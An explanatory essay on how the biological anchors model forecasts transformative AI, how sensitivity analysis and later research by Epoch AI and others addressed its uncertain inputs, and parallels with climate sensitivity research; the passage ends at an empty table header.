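# How sensitivity findings redirected AI forecasting research, and whether the research reduced the uncertainty

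## How a timeline model is built and what its inputs are

An AI timeline model is a quantitative estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. Most forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters can't directly measure how far away such a system is, so they choose a quantity they can measure, usually training computation, and estimate how much a transformative system would need and when somebody could afford it. Some of these estimates are uncertain by factors of a thousand or more. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published several long reports of this kind and named the inputs they trusted least. Several organisations then studied some of those inputs. Whether their work made the dates more certain depends partly on how the models turn inputs into dates.

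Much of the later work started from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called the bio anchors report. Cotra wrote it as a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. The report measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program, took roughly 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and was the most expensive training run of 2019.

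Similar forecasts were made in the 1990s. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that writers such as Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put its arrival somewhere between 2010 and 2030. They left out the cost of finding the right program to run on that computer, which Cotra's report tries to estimate. She preferred this approach to extrapolating from what AI systems can already do, because people disagree greatly about how to measure that. One person counts the share of jobs automated and concludes that human-level AI is a thousand years away, while another counts vision and language as solved and expects it within a few years.

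### From a brain to a training run

The first step is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith investigated this separately, and the central argument is based on synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which gives a total of roughly 1e15 FLOP per second. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to perform about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Some people find this argument far too simple and suspect that the brain performs more computation than it counts. Cotra told Filan that the estimate is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

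Cotra centres her estimate of the computation a transformative model would need on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's figure. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second, about three or four words for a language model. The factor of ten combines two guesses. A model could probably transform the economy with somewhat less than full human ability, which lowers the requirement by perhaps one order of magnitude, but engineers tend to build things a couple of orders of magnitude less efficiently than evolution does.

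From the size of the model she gets the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Existing networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects 0.1 to 10 such passes per second to be enough for work at human speed. Her central figure is 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A model with more parameters needs more training examples, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

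training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds. The number of training examples is K × P^α, where α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many examples.

Cotra tries the formula on a smaller case, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and one hour of play per example. With K at 1,700 the model needs about 6.5e10 examples, and the total is 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at a price she thought optimistic for 2020. (The printed line has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs. Her total only comes out with 3e9.)

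### Effective horizon length

H is the effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model predicts the next word, and its guess can be checked against the text immediately. A model that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before it wins or loses, and the whole game counts as a single training example. Cotra gave Filan both of these cases, as well as the longer case of an animal that lives for years before it reproduces or fails to. Since H multiplies everything else in the formula, a horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much compute.

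Cotra found plausible arguments that a transformative model would need a long horizon and that a short one would be enough. Such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that ability evolved through selection over generations that lasted months or years, which suggests a horizon of similar length. A short horizon might be enough because predicting what comes next might teach a model most of what it needs, and researchers might split long tasks into short steps of reasoning and train on those. OpenAI's Dota program reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts twenty.

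Real tasks also mix horizons, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one toy calculation, Cotra gives a fraction q of the training data to the shortest-horizon skills, the same fraction of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the effective horizon from about 4.4 subjective years to 15 minutes. She had no good way to choose a value for q, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

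### The six anchors

She therefore kept six hypotheses and weighted them. Three use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons. The other three each start from a different biological quantity, or anchor. The medians below are for a model trained with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training resembles the computation of one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
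| Short-horizon neural network | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with examples of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
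| None of these | The requirement exceeds all six | not estimated | 10% |

The two extremes are simple multiplications. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because machines need many more examples than children do (GPT-3, a 2020 large language model, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading). For evolution, she assumed about 1e21 creatures alive at any time over 1e16 seconds, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's.

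She then lowered the probability of small compute requirements, because some company would presumably have trained a transformative model already if 1e23 FLOP were enough. She set the probability of any requirement below that level to zero and discounted values up to 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28, but barely changed the anchors with higher compute estimates.

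The weights are judgements, and Cotra presents them as such. She treats the long-horizon hypothesis as a naive default that errs on the cautious side, and puts 80% on either it or a hypothesis that requires less compute being right. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find some of the available shortcuts. Her text gives 20% to short horizons and 15% to long ones, but the summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reverses these two figures. Together, the anchors produce a training requirement that spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

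### From a requirement to a date

The second half of the model asks when a developer could afford such a training run. Three trends decide this.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which researchers reduce the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that this requirement halves every two to three years, a yearly factor of about 1.3 at the middle of that range, up to a limit that differs by anchor. In her projection, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Willingness to spend, meaning the cost of the largest training run, doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

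Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Tom Davidson, who used the term in a later model for Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

A rough calculation for 2035 shows how the inputs combine. The projection starts in 2025 with a largest training run of $1 billion and a price of 4e17 FLOP per dollar. By 2035, spending has doubled five times to $32 billion and a dollar buys sixteen times as much compute, so the developer can afford about 2e29 FLOP. If better algorithms have halved the compute needed every 2.5 years since 2020, each FLOP in 2035 does the work of 64 in 2020. Effective compute is then about 1.3e31 FLOP, just above the short-horizon median. The model repeats this calculation for every year, and the probability it assigns to a year is the share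 of the requirement distribution that lies below that year's effective compute.

The median is 2052. In Epoch AI's table, the probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. The later post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. The curve flattens late in the century partly because of the limits she imposed. *examining evolution as an upper bound for agi timelines* notes that algorithmic gains end after about 45 years and price declines end after about 50. After that, only economic growth makes larger runs affordable. The 10% weight on "none of these" also counts as no transformative AI before 2100.

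Strictly speaking, the model estimates when a developer could afford one very large training run. Transformative AI could come later if developers lack the data or training environments, or earlier if several specialised systems together did what Cotra imagined a single model doing. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky leaned towards thinking the report's dates are too late. He thought it treated horizon length, which he calls task type, too cautiously, and technical reviewers had told Open Philanthropy that this was the most contentious part of the analysis. *Biological Anchors* recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether and expected AI sooner.

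### What a sensitivity analysis does

A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. In the simplest version, the modeller moves one input from the low end of its credible range to the high end, holds the others fixed and notes how far the date moves. As a crude example, the rates above together raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, so until some limit binds, each order of magnitude added to the training requirement delays the date by about two and a half years. Stretching the horizon from one second to a billion seconds adds nine orders of magnitude, which delays the date by some 23 years, and by more in practice because the limits would bind before then. Changing the halving time for algorithms from two years to three matters much less, since an increase of seven orders of magnitude in effective compute then takes about 19 years instead of 17.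 On these ranges, horizon length looks like the dominant parameter, the input whose uncertainty accounts for most of the uncertainty in the output. But if the modeller considered any halving time between one year and five credible, the same increase would take anywhere from 12 to 21 years, and algorithmic progress would matter four times as much with no change to the equations. An input entered as a single number has no range, so it will seem not to matter at all.

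In preparing the bio anchors report, Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the organisers of a forecasting tournament kept her model and her training requirement but replaced the other three inputs with values from superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), and the output differed substantially from hers.

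The answer also depends on which output you look at. Cotra told Filan that when she tried giving all six anchors equal weight, the median and the probability of transformative AI within thirty years barely changed. But the probability within five or ten years changed quite a bit, and Open Philanthropy cared most about the near-term probability.

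## What it means for research to narrow a forecast

After a sensitivity analysis identifies an important input, the natural next step is to study that input in the hope of narrowing its range of credible values. Suppose forecasters initially believe that training a transformative model would take between 1e30 and 1e36 FLOP. If a study changes their range to 1e32 to 1e34, the range has narrowed. But a good study can also change it to 1e27 to 1e33, which still spans six orders of magnitude but is centred three orders lower. That shift matters to anyone planning around the model's predicted arrival date, even though forecasters are no more certain of the input.

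The range can also grow, often because the original one was too narrow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the bio anchors report was overconfident, partly because it uses single fixed values for the halving times for compute prices and for algorithms. Researchers who study such an input and replace its fixed value with an honest range have widened the range, even though they know more than before.

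Or researchers may redefine the input and measure something else. The bio anchors report needs the effective horizon length. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the task time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a system completes at a stated success rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats METR's results as evidence about Cotra's horizons, and rules out the shortest of them because AI systems already handle most tasks that take people seconds. But a model that learned mostly from short training examples may handle much longer tasks, so measuring the task time horizon precisely doesn't narrow the range of estimates for the effective horizon length unless somebody also shows how the two are related.

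### A gap divided by a growth rate

Even when an input does narrow, the forecast date may not. A stripped-down timeline model is enough to see why. Let G be the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the effective compute that developers can afford now and the amount a transformative model needs. Let g be the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year. If growth is constant,

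years to arrival = G / g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. It compares growth of 3.6-fold a year, which it attributes to Cotra's and Davidson's models, with growth of 10.7-fold a year, which comes from later Epoch AI figures. Both are faster than the 2.5-fold a year in the rough calculation for Cotra's trends after 2025. Growth of 3.6-fold a year adds 0.56 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6). Dividing the gap by the yearly gain gives the number of years needed to close it.

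| | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude gained per year | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Years to close a gap of 12 orders | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Years added by one more order | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Years spanned by a range of 22 orders | about 40 | about 21 |

Cotra's combined anchors span 22 orders of magnitude. Developers know roughly how much compute they can afford today, so the gap between that amount and the training requirement is about as uncertain as the requirement itself. If the estimates of the gap are centred on twelve orders, they run from 1 to 23. Transformative AI is then 2 to 41 years away if affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 1 to 22 years away if it grows 10.7-fold. A forecaster who switches to the faster rate cuts the range of dates almost in half without learning anything about how much compute a transformative model needs.

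Removing uncertainty about an input can also widen the forecast. Suppose forecasters put the gap at 6 to 18 orders of magnitude and growth at 8-fold to 10.7-fold a year, which makes arrival 6 to 20 years away. A study then finds that growth is exactly 3.6-fold a year. Growth is no longer uncertain, but arrival is now 11 to 32 years away, so the range of dates has grown from 14 years to almost 22.

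As developers close the gap, a disagreement about the growth rate has less effect on the date, even if nobody resolves it. The choice between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth changes the date by about ten years when twelve orders of magnitude remain, and by about three years when four remain.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice among Cotra's horizons matters little compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor gives nearly the same estimates as using all of them. This is fair for the median, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, but much less convincing for the range. The medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a difference that would take about 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth, or 7 years at 10.7-fold. Either way, that is more than half of the total wait.

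All of these figures assume constant growth, which is probably wrong. Under the limits Cotra imposed, later orders of magnitude take longer than earlier ones, so the late end of the range moves later. If AI speeds up AI research, growth rises instead and the late end moves earlier.

### Why a sound study can add uncertainty

On average, research does reduce uncertainty, at least by the forecaster's own lights. This follows from the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory. Let X be the result of a study that a forecaster has not seen yet. Then

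Var(G) = E[Var(G | X)] + Var(E[G | X])

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Var(G) is the forecaster's variance for the gap before the study. E[Var(G | X)] is the variance she expects afterwards, averaged over the study's possible results. Var(E[G | X]) measures how far she expects the result to move her best estimate. Since that term can't be negative, the variance she expects afterwards is never larger than the variance she has now. The law also implies that she should expect her range to narrow most from the studies she expects to move her estimate most.

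But this claim is about the average over possible results, and she will get only one of them. Suppose one study has put the gap at 9 to 11 orders of magnitude, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is right. She gives the other 10% to a rival estimate of 14 to 16. If each interval covers two standard deviations on either side of its centre, her variance is 2.5.

She is now waiting for a second study, which she expects to pick the correct interval nine times out of ten. It has an 82% chance of agreeing with the first, which would lower her variance to 0.55. It has an 18% chance of reporting 14 to 16, in which case she would think the two intervals equally likely and her variance would rise to 6.5. The average of the two outcomes is 1.6, which is below her current variance of 2.5, as the law requires. But if the second study reports 14 to 16, she will be much less certain of the date.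 With growth of 10.7-fold a year, her standard deviation for it would rise from about 1.5 years to 2.5.

The increase is correct when two narrow intervals don't overlap, because at least one study must contain a mistake that its error bars don't cover. She could avoid the increase by pooling the studies with the usual formula for independent measurements, which always gives a smaller error than either study has alone. But her new interval would be 11.8 to 13.2 orders of magnitude, entirely outside both studies' intervals.

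### Forty years of work on climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have been trying for much longer to narrow one important input, climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues put it near 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. They thought scientists had estimated the direct heating from the extra carbon dioxide to within 25%. Most of the uncertainty came from feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, water vapour and snow cover that strengthen or weaken the warming.

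Their range came from five computer simulations by two American groups, and only one of the five had been published. Syukuro Manabe's group got 2 to 3°C, and James Hansen's got 3.5 and 3.9°C. Charney and colleagues judged that Manabe's models probably understated the feedbacks and that Hansen's overstated them. They therefore took 2°C as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's simulations, as an upper bound. They then widened the range by half a degree at the bottom and a full degree at the top, because high clouds made them less sure of the upper bound. They described the bounds as informed guesses at best.

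The range hardly changed for the next four decades, as Sousounis (2020) recounts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted it in its first report in 1990. The IPCC raised the low end to 2°C in 2007 but moved it back to 1.5°C in 2013, so the range was the same as in 1979, although there was now much more evidence behind it. The IPCC also now called the range "likely", meaning that it had at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, whereas Charney's group had given only a "probable error".

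Researchers narrowed the forecast by combining different kinds of evidence. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) drew on evidence from individual feedbacks, the temperature record since industrialisation, and climates in the distant past. In Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*, members of the team explain that they first worked out what limits each line of evidence could place on sensitivity, and where it could place none. All three lines were difficult to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C, and past climates provided the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C. The team's 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C.

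Sherwood and colleagues attribute the narrower range partly to a better understanding of feedbacks and partly to agreement among three largely independent lines of evidence. To see why independence matters, suppose each line of evidence is three times as probable at a sensitivity of 3°C as at 1.5°C. If their errors are independent, the combined evidence is 27 times as probable at 3°C. If they all share the same error, the factor stays close to three. Some of the narrowing also depends on how analysts combine the evidence. When Sherwood and colleagues tried other plausible assumptions, the 66% range could fall anywhere within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

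In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the 1979 range, and a best estimate of 3°C, the same as that of Charney's group. Its very likely range was 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*, a short summary of the 2021 report, attribute the narrower range to better knowledge of climate processes, evidence from past climates and the climate's response to warming influences.

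AI forecasters don't yet have anything like this agreement for the training requirement. Cotra's six anchors are rival hypotheses, and at least four of them start from the same estimate of the brain's computation, so they wouldn't be independent evidence even if they agreed.

A precise figure for climate sensitivity also wouldn't have been enough to predict, in 1979, when the warming would come. Charney and colleagues expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Growth of 2% would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and heat uptake by the oceans could delay the warming by several decades more. Sensitivity is the amount of warming a doubling causes, while the date depends on how fast emissions grow, much as the date of transformative AI depends on g as well as on G.

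### Negative learning

New technical information can also lead scientists' beliefs away from what later turns out to be the right answer. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) studied cases of this, which they call negative learning. These cases differ from the earlier examples, in which new evidence was assumed to move people towards the truth, even if they became less certain for a while.

One of their cases is the ozone layer. By the early 1980s, better measurements of reactions between gases had helped to lower forecasts of how much ozone industrial chemicals would destroy. Models projected an eventual loss of only 2 to 4% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level, and governments that preferred to wait for more research found support in those figures. But the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which chemists had assumed were too slow to matter. Scientists then discovered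 the ozone hole over Antarctica, and losses further from the poles were also larger than predicted. In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Paul Crutzen and Michael Oppenheimer argue that science is particularly likely to mislead policy makers in this way when it combines limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster also simulated the problem with DICE, an economic model of climate policy. Their simulated world has an extra feedback that raises the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide by 40%. An imaginary observer, whose model lacks this feedback, watches the temperature from 2000 to 2040 and revises her estimate of climate sensitivity every ten years. She sees more warming than she expected and attributes it to a higher sensitivity, the only explanation her model allows. When the true sensitivity is 1.5, 3 or 5°C, her range narrows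 around values that are too high. Yet with a true sensitivity of 3°C she still predicts too little future warming, because warming from the missing feedback doesn't grow the way warming from a higher sensitivity would. She then cuts emissions too little until 2100, when she learns the truth, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars.

The law of total variance does not rule this out, because it only describes what a forecaster should expect if her own probabilities are right. The observer gave no probability to the feedback that was really there. A timeline forecaster would be in the same position if she kept refining her estimate of g but growth actually sped up as AI took over research. Her range for g could become very narrow and her dates would still be too late.

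Growth rates can also change while people are studying them, which climate sensitivity mostly doesn't. Demographers mistook the temporary rise in fertility during the American baby boom for a new long-term trend. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission underestimated the generating costs of future nuclear plants by a factor of five, and its most conservative outlooks in the mid-1970s overestimated American nuclear capacity in 2000 by more than a factor of eight. The growth of effective compute depends on investment and on researchers' ideas, so it resembles these cases at least as much as it resembles a physical constant.

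Negative learning is easy to miss when every forecast is about the same event. In the simulation, the observer's forecasts of the temperature in 2150 become more accurate between 2000 and 2080. But by 2080 she is forecasting 70 years ahead instead of 150, which is easier. When Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster compared only forecasts that looked 100 years ahead, her errors grew with each revision, despite the extra decades of data. Forecasts of transformative AI have the same problem, since they are all about one event that gets closer every year.

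## Which inputs were flagged, and who took them up

In 2021, Filan asked Cotra which inputs people should take most care over. She put the brain's computation first, because it enters every anchor directly or indirectly, and effective horizon length second. But the brain estimate isn't what makes her training requirement so uncertain.

This follows from Cotra's formula. If a model's parameters grow in proportion to its FLOP per subjective second (F), the requirement in the neural network anchors grows as F^1.8, so a brain ten times as powerful as she assumed would raise it about 63-fold. Her uncertainty of a couple of orders of magnitude about the brain's computing power becomes almost four orders in the requirement. That is still much less than the seven orders between her short and long horizons, and the lifetime and evolution anchors widen the total range to 22. She expected errors from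 outside the model to be considerable, but smaller than that.

Cotra told Filan that the brain estimate was important enough for Open Philanthropy to have Carlsmith investigate nothing else. Nobody had directly studied horizon length. Cotra had a particular reason to worry about it, because horizons seemed to be getting longer. The Atari-playing programs of 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, while the Dota and StarCraft programs of 2020 had horizons of five to ten minutes. A forecaster who extrapolated from existing tasks would therefore probably underestimate horizon length.

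She also suggested testing her method by training a model on a puzzle game whose levels take a good player an hour and give no score until solved. If training takes about as much compute as an hour-long horizon implies, her method holds up. If it takes far less, she would put much more weight on short horizons. The hard part would be finding a game with enough levels.

Cotra thought forecasters knew less about algorithmic progress than about hardware prices or spending, the other two inputs outside the training requirement. One of her two sources on it was a 2020 OpenAI post on how much less computation a program needed to match the 2012 standard on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The other was a 2013 report by Katja Grace on progress in six kinds of algorithm. She said she had basically nothing to go on for where algorithmic gains would run out.

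### Moving one input at a time

During the conversation Cotra changed several inputs in her spreadsheet and read out the results.

| Change | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will already spend $100 billion on a run, not $1 billion | Within five years | 3% | 10% |
| Spending doubles every year, not every two and a half years | By 2036 | 20% | 25% |
| Algorithms stop improving | By 2036 | 20% | 12% |
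| Algorithms stop improving | By 2100 | about 80% | 60% |
| The chance that no anchor is enough stays at 10%, instead of falling to 3% by 2100 | By 2100 | about 80% | 70% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the changes aren't equally plausible. Multiplying today's spending by a hundred is a large change, and removing all algorithmic progress is larger still. But, as with the weights on the anchors, the effect clearly depends on the date. A higher starting budget matters most in the first few years, since spending ends up at 1% of GDP either way. Raising that ceiling to 10% of GDP mostly affects the middle and end of the century. Spending reaches the ceiling in 2050 under the original settings and around 2035 with a one-year doubling time.

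Cotra concluded that "basically everything is a big deal", which is a bit too pessimistic for the decision Open Philanthropy faced. Since 2016 it had worked on the assumption that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and it wanted to know whether there was a good case for that. The 2036 probability stays at or above 10% in every check, even the one with no algorithmic progress, so an input can greatly affect the forecast date without changing what a funder does.

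Some of her other remarks were closer to requests for research. She would have liked to replace her spending curve with a model of firms' incentives, including how much of the profit from a transformative model its developer could keep and how much firms could borrow. She said she would be very excited by a piece on where hardware progress would stop, when and why. She also advised newcomers to try to settle one of the open questions in her report, such as hardware or algorithmic progress.

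### Evidence that a flag caused research

Researchers later studied several of these inputs, but it is harder to establish that they did so because Cotra had flagged them. The best evidence is a statement to that effect from the people who did the work or paid for it. Funding or staff links between the modellers and the researchers are weaker evidence, because a funder can back work that researchers already wanted to do. Timing alone is weaker still, because interest in AI grew so much after 2020 that almost any study of AI trends would have come out after Cotra's report, even if its authors had never read the report.

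Carlsmith's investigation and a project on algorithms both meet the highest standard, since Cotra gave the reason for each herself. She told Filan that since the report was finished, Open Philanthropy had been working with a grantee to collect data on algorithmic progress, because few people had done so systematically. As she understood it, the grantee would identify the algorithms that mattered most to companies and trace the history of each. For a search problem, for example, he would record when researchers cut the number of steps from N³ to N² log N, where N is the size of the problem. He would then convert those formulas into actual speeds for problems of a realistic size. For some problems, mathematicians have also proved a minimum number of steps, so he could tell when no further improvement of this kind was possible.

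Cotra didn't name the grantee. The description partly fits Neil Thompson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose grant covered the effect of better algorithms on economic growth, the computation that machine learning methods use and the cost of deep learning projects. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists the grant as $275,344, awarded in November 2020. Open Philanthropy doubled the amount the following year. In March 2022 Thompson received a further $13.3 million over four years, according to Good Ventures, to hire staff and expand his lab. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* describes the larger project as analysing how progress in computing creates economic growth. That question is much broader than Cotra's, so even if Thompson was her grantee, her report can explain only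 part of what the money paid for.

### Yudkowsky and Grace in 2013

The motive is on record in an older case. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) considers what happens when an AI system works on making itself more intelligent. Progress could accelerate into what he and others call an intelligence explosion if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but not if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, released Grace's report on 2 August of the same year (MIRI 2013).

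MIRI wrote in the announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, that it collected the data to shed light on "the question of intelligence explosion microeconomics". It had also circulated an early draft on a mailing list of that name. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites Yudkowsky in her first paragraph and then explains what each measurement would imply about an intelligence explosion. For example, if algorithms reliably became twice as good in half a year to five years, one might expect the explosion to take about that long. Large jumps would suggest an abrupt transition in which one group could pull far ahead.

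The question in Yudkowsky's title prompted Grace's report. It is less certain that the paper itself did, because MIRI refers only to the question, and the same small group was discussing both.

The report only partly answered Yudkowsky's question about how improvement relates to effort, because Grace found effort hard to measure. Even for a chess program written by one person, she couldn't tell how many hours it had taken or how many of the ideas came from other people, so most of her data are about improvement alone. In the areas she studied, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, but rates of improvement varied widely. Programs for one kind of logic puzzle improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, while some programs for planning problems doubled in speed every year. Grace called the paper a collection of first glances and warned that people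 tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest.

Seven years later, Cotra used those preliminary results for a different purpose, to estimate how quickly the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall. They were one of two sources for that estimate, which was the input she trusted least. The link from the original question to the study is well documented, but the parameter was still poorly measured, and nobody seems to have improved the data much in the intervening years.

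### Epoch AI's founding and funding

Epoch AI took up more of Cotra's inputs than any other organisation. It started in April 2022, and in its founding statement it described two lines of work, analysing trends in machine learning and building forecasting models. Its seven founders expected the trends to supply values for the models' parameters, and expected building the models to show which trends were most important to analyse. This plan is very close to using a sensitivity analysis to set a research agenda. Anson Ho, one of the founders, had just written a guide to Cotra's report.

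The founders' statement is good evidence of a general intention, but it doesn't connect any particular input with any particular study. Their best-known paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers the training computation of more than a hundred models, came out before they founded the organisation, which further complicates the connection. In 2025, the director Jaime Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI began as an effort to collect and organise data on AI models, and that little public analysis of these trends existed when it started. He was filling a gap in the public record that Cotra's model made more important, but that anyone interested in AI could have noticed.

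The financial and staff links are much easier to document. The founders described a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and listed Tom Davidson, who was then working there, as an adviser along with Thompson. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.96 million for Epoch in June 2022 and another $6.9 million in 2023, which it described as support for understanding the pace of progress in AI and forecasting its development and economic effects. Good Ventures lists a further $4.1 million in February 2025, and there was also a grant of $188,558 for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations". These four grants total $13.2 million, a little less than Thompson's MIT research received. Three of them are for general support, and none has a public description that ties it to a particular input.

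The compute paper came before any of these grants, so Open Philanthropy was backing a team that had already chosen its subject. The money plausibly increased the amount of work. Epoch had 13 staff when it wrote its *2022 impact report*, and the only funding the report listed was the first Open Philanthropy grant. Without that grant, the same people might well have studied the same trends, but probably fewer of them and more slowly.

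By January 2026, Cotra and Davidson held two of the four seats on Epoch's board (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch only acquired its own board in 2025, so their membership is little evidence about the early studies.

The same review quotes two people who build or use timeline models. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote that timelines were a crux for its AI grants and that Epoch's reports had often supplied parameter values for Coefficient Giving's updated analysis. Muehlhauser had also investigated Thompson's first grant. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that he and his colleagues had used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, to set the rate of software progress in their next model. Epoch selected these testimonials while raising money, but both describe a specific use.

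They describe forecasters using measurements in timeline models, though, which doesn't show that the models prompted the measurements. The index originated separately, in a joint paper that Google DeepMind commissioned on how to compare AI models that had taken different tests. Timeline forecasters found a use for it later.

### Research that would have happened anyway

Some of the relevant measurements are older than Cotra's report. OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, on the growth of the largest training runs, in 2018. Cotra estimated how many training examples a large model needs mainly from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. Kaplan's group had tested language models with between 100,000 and a billion parameters, and the GPT-3 paper soon extended the pattern to 175 billion. AI developers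 want to know how large a model to train on a given budget, so they had good reason to do this work whether or not anyone was forecasting transformative AI. Cotra thought more such studies, on more varied kinds of model, would help her.

Governments were another source of demand. According to its *2023 Impact Report*, Epoch AI advised the British government's technology department and the European Commission's research centre in 2023, and submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. After an American executive order required developers to report certain models, Epoch examined which models trained on biological data the order would cover. In 2025 it released a tool that projects how many models will exceed a given amount of training computation, and said such projections are highly relevant to regulation. They would also be useful to timeline modellers, but regulators are the more obvious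 users.

Paying clients also shaped Epoch's research agenda. Epoch counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Google DeepMind paid for its report on AI in 2030, and an energy research organisation paid for one on the electricity that AI training uses. Sevilla wrote that such partnerships help Epoch identify more urgent and relevant projects. By then, a sensitivity analysis from 2020 was at most one of many influences on what Epoch chose to study.

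The influence of one model on another is easier to trace. In 2023 Epoch wrote that it was developing a model of AI and economic growth that would build on Davidson's and treat investment more realistically. In 2025 it released GATE, a model in which firms invest in AI hardware and research, automate more work and reinvest some of the proceeds. This is close to how Cotra had wanted spending to be modelled. Epoch acknowledged that GATE still needed calibration against real data, so modelling investment better has introduced several new uncertain inputs.

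### The inputs that attracted work

The table lists what Cotra said in 2021 alongside what followed. Its mentions of funding and staff refer to the links between Epoch and Open Philanthropy.

| Input | Cotra's view in 2021 | Who took it up | Evidence that her flag was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
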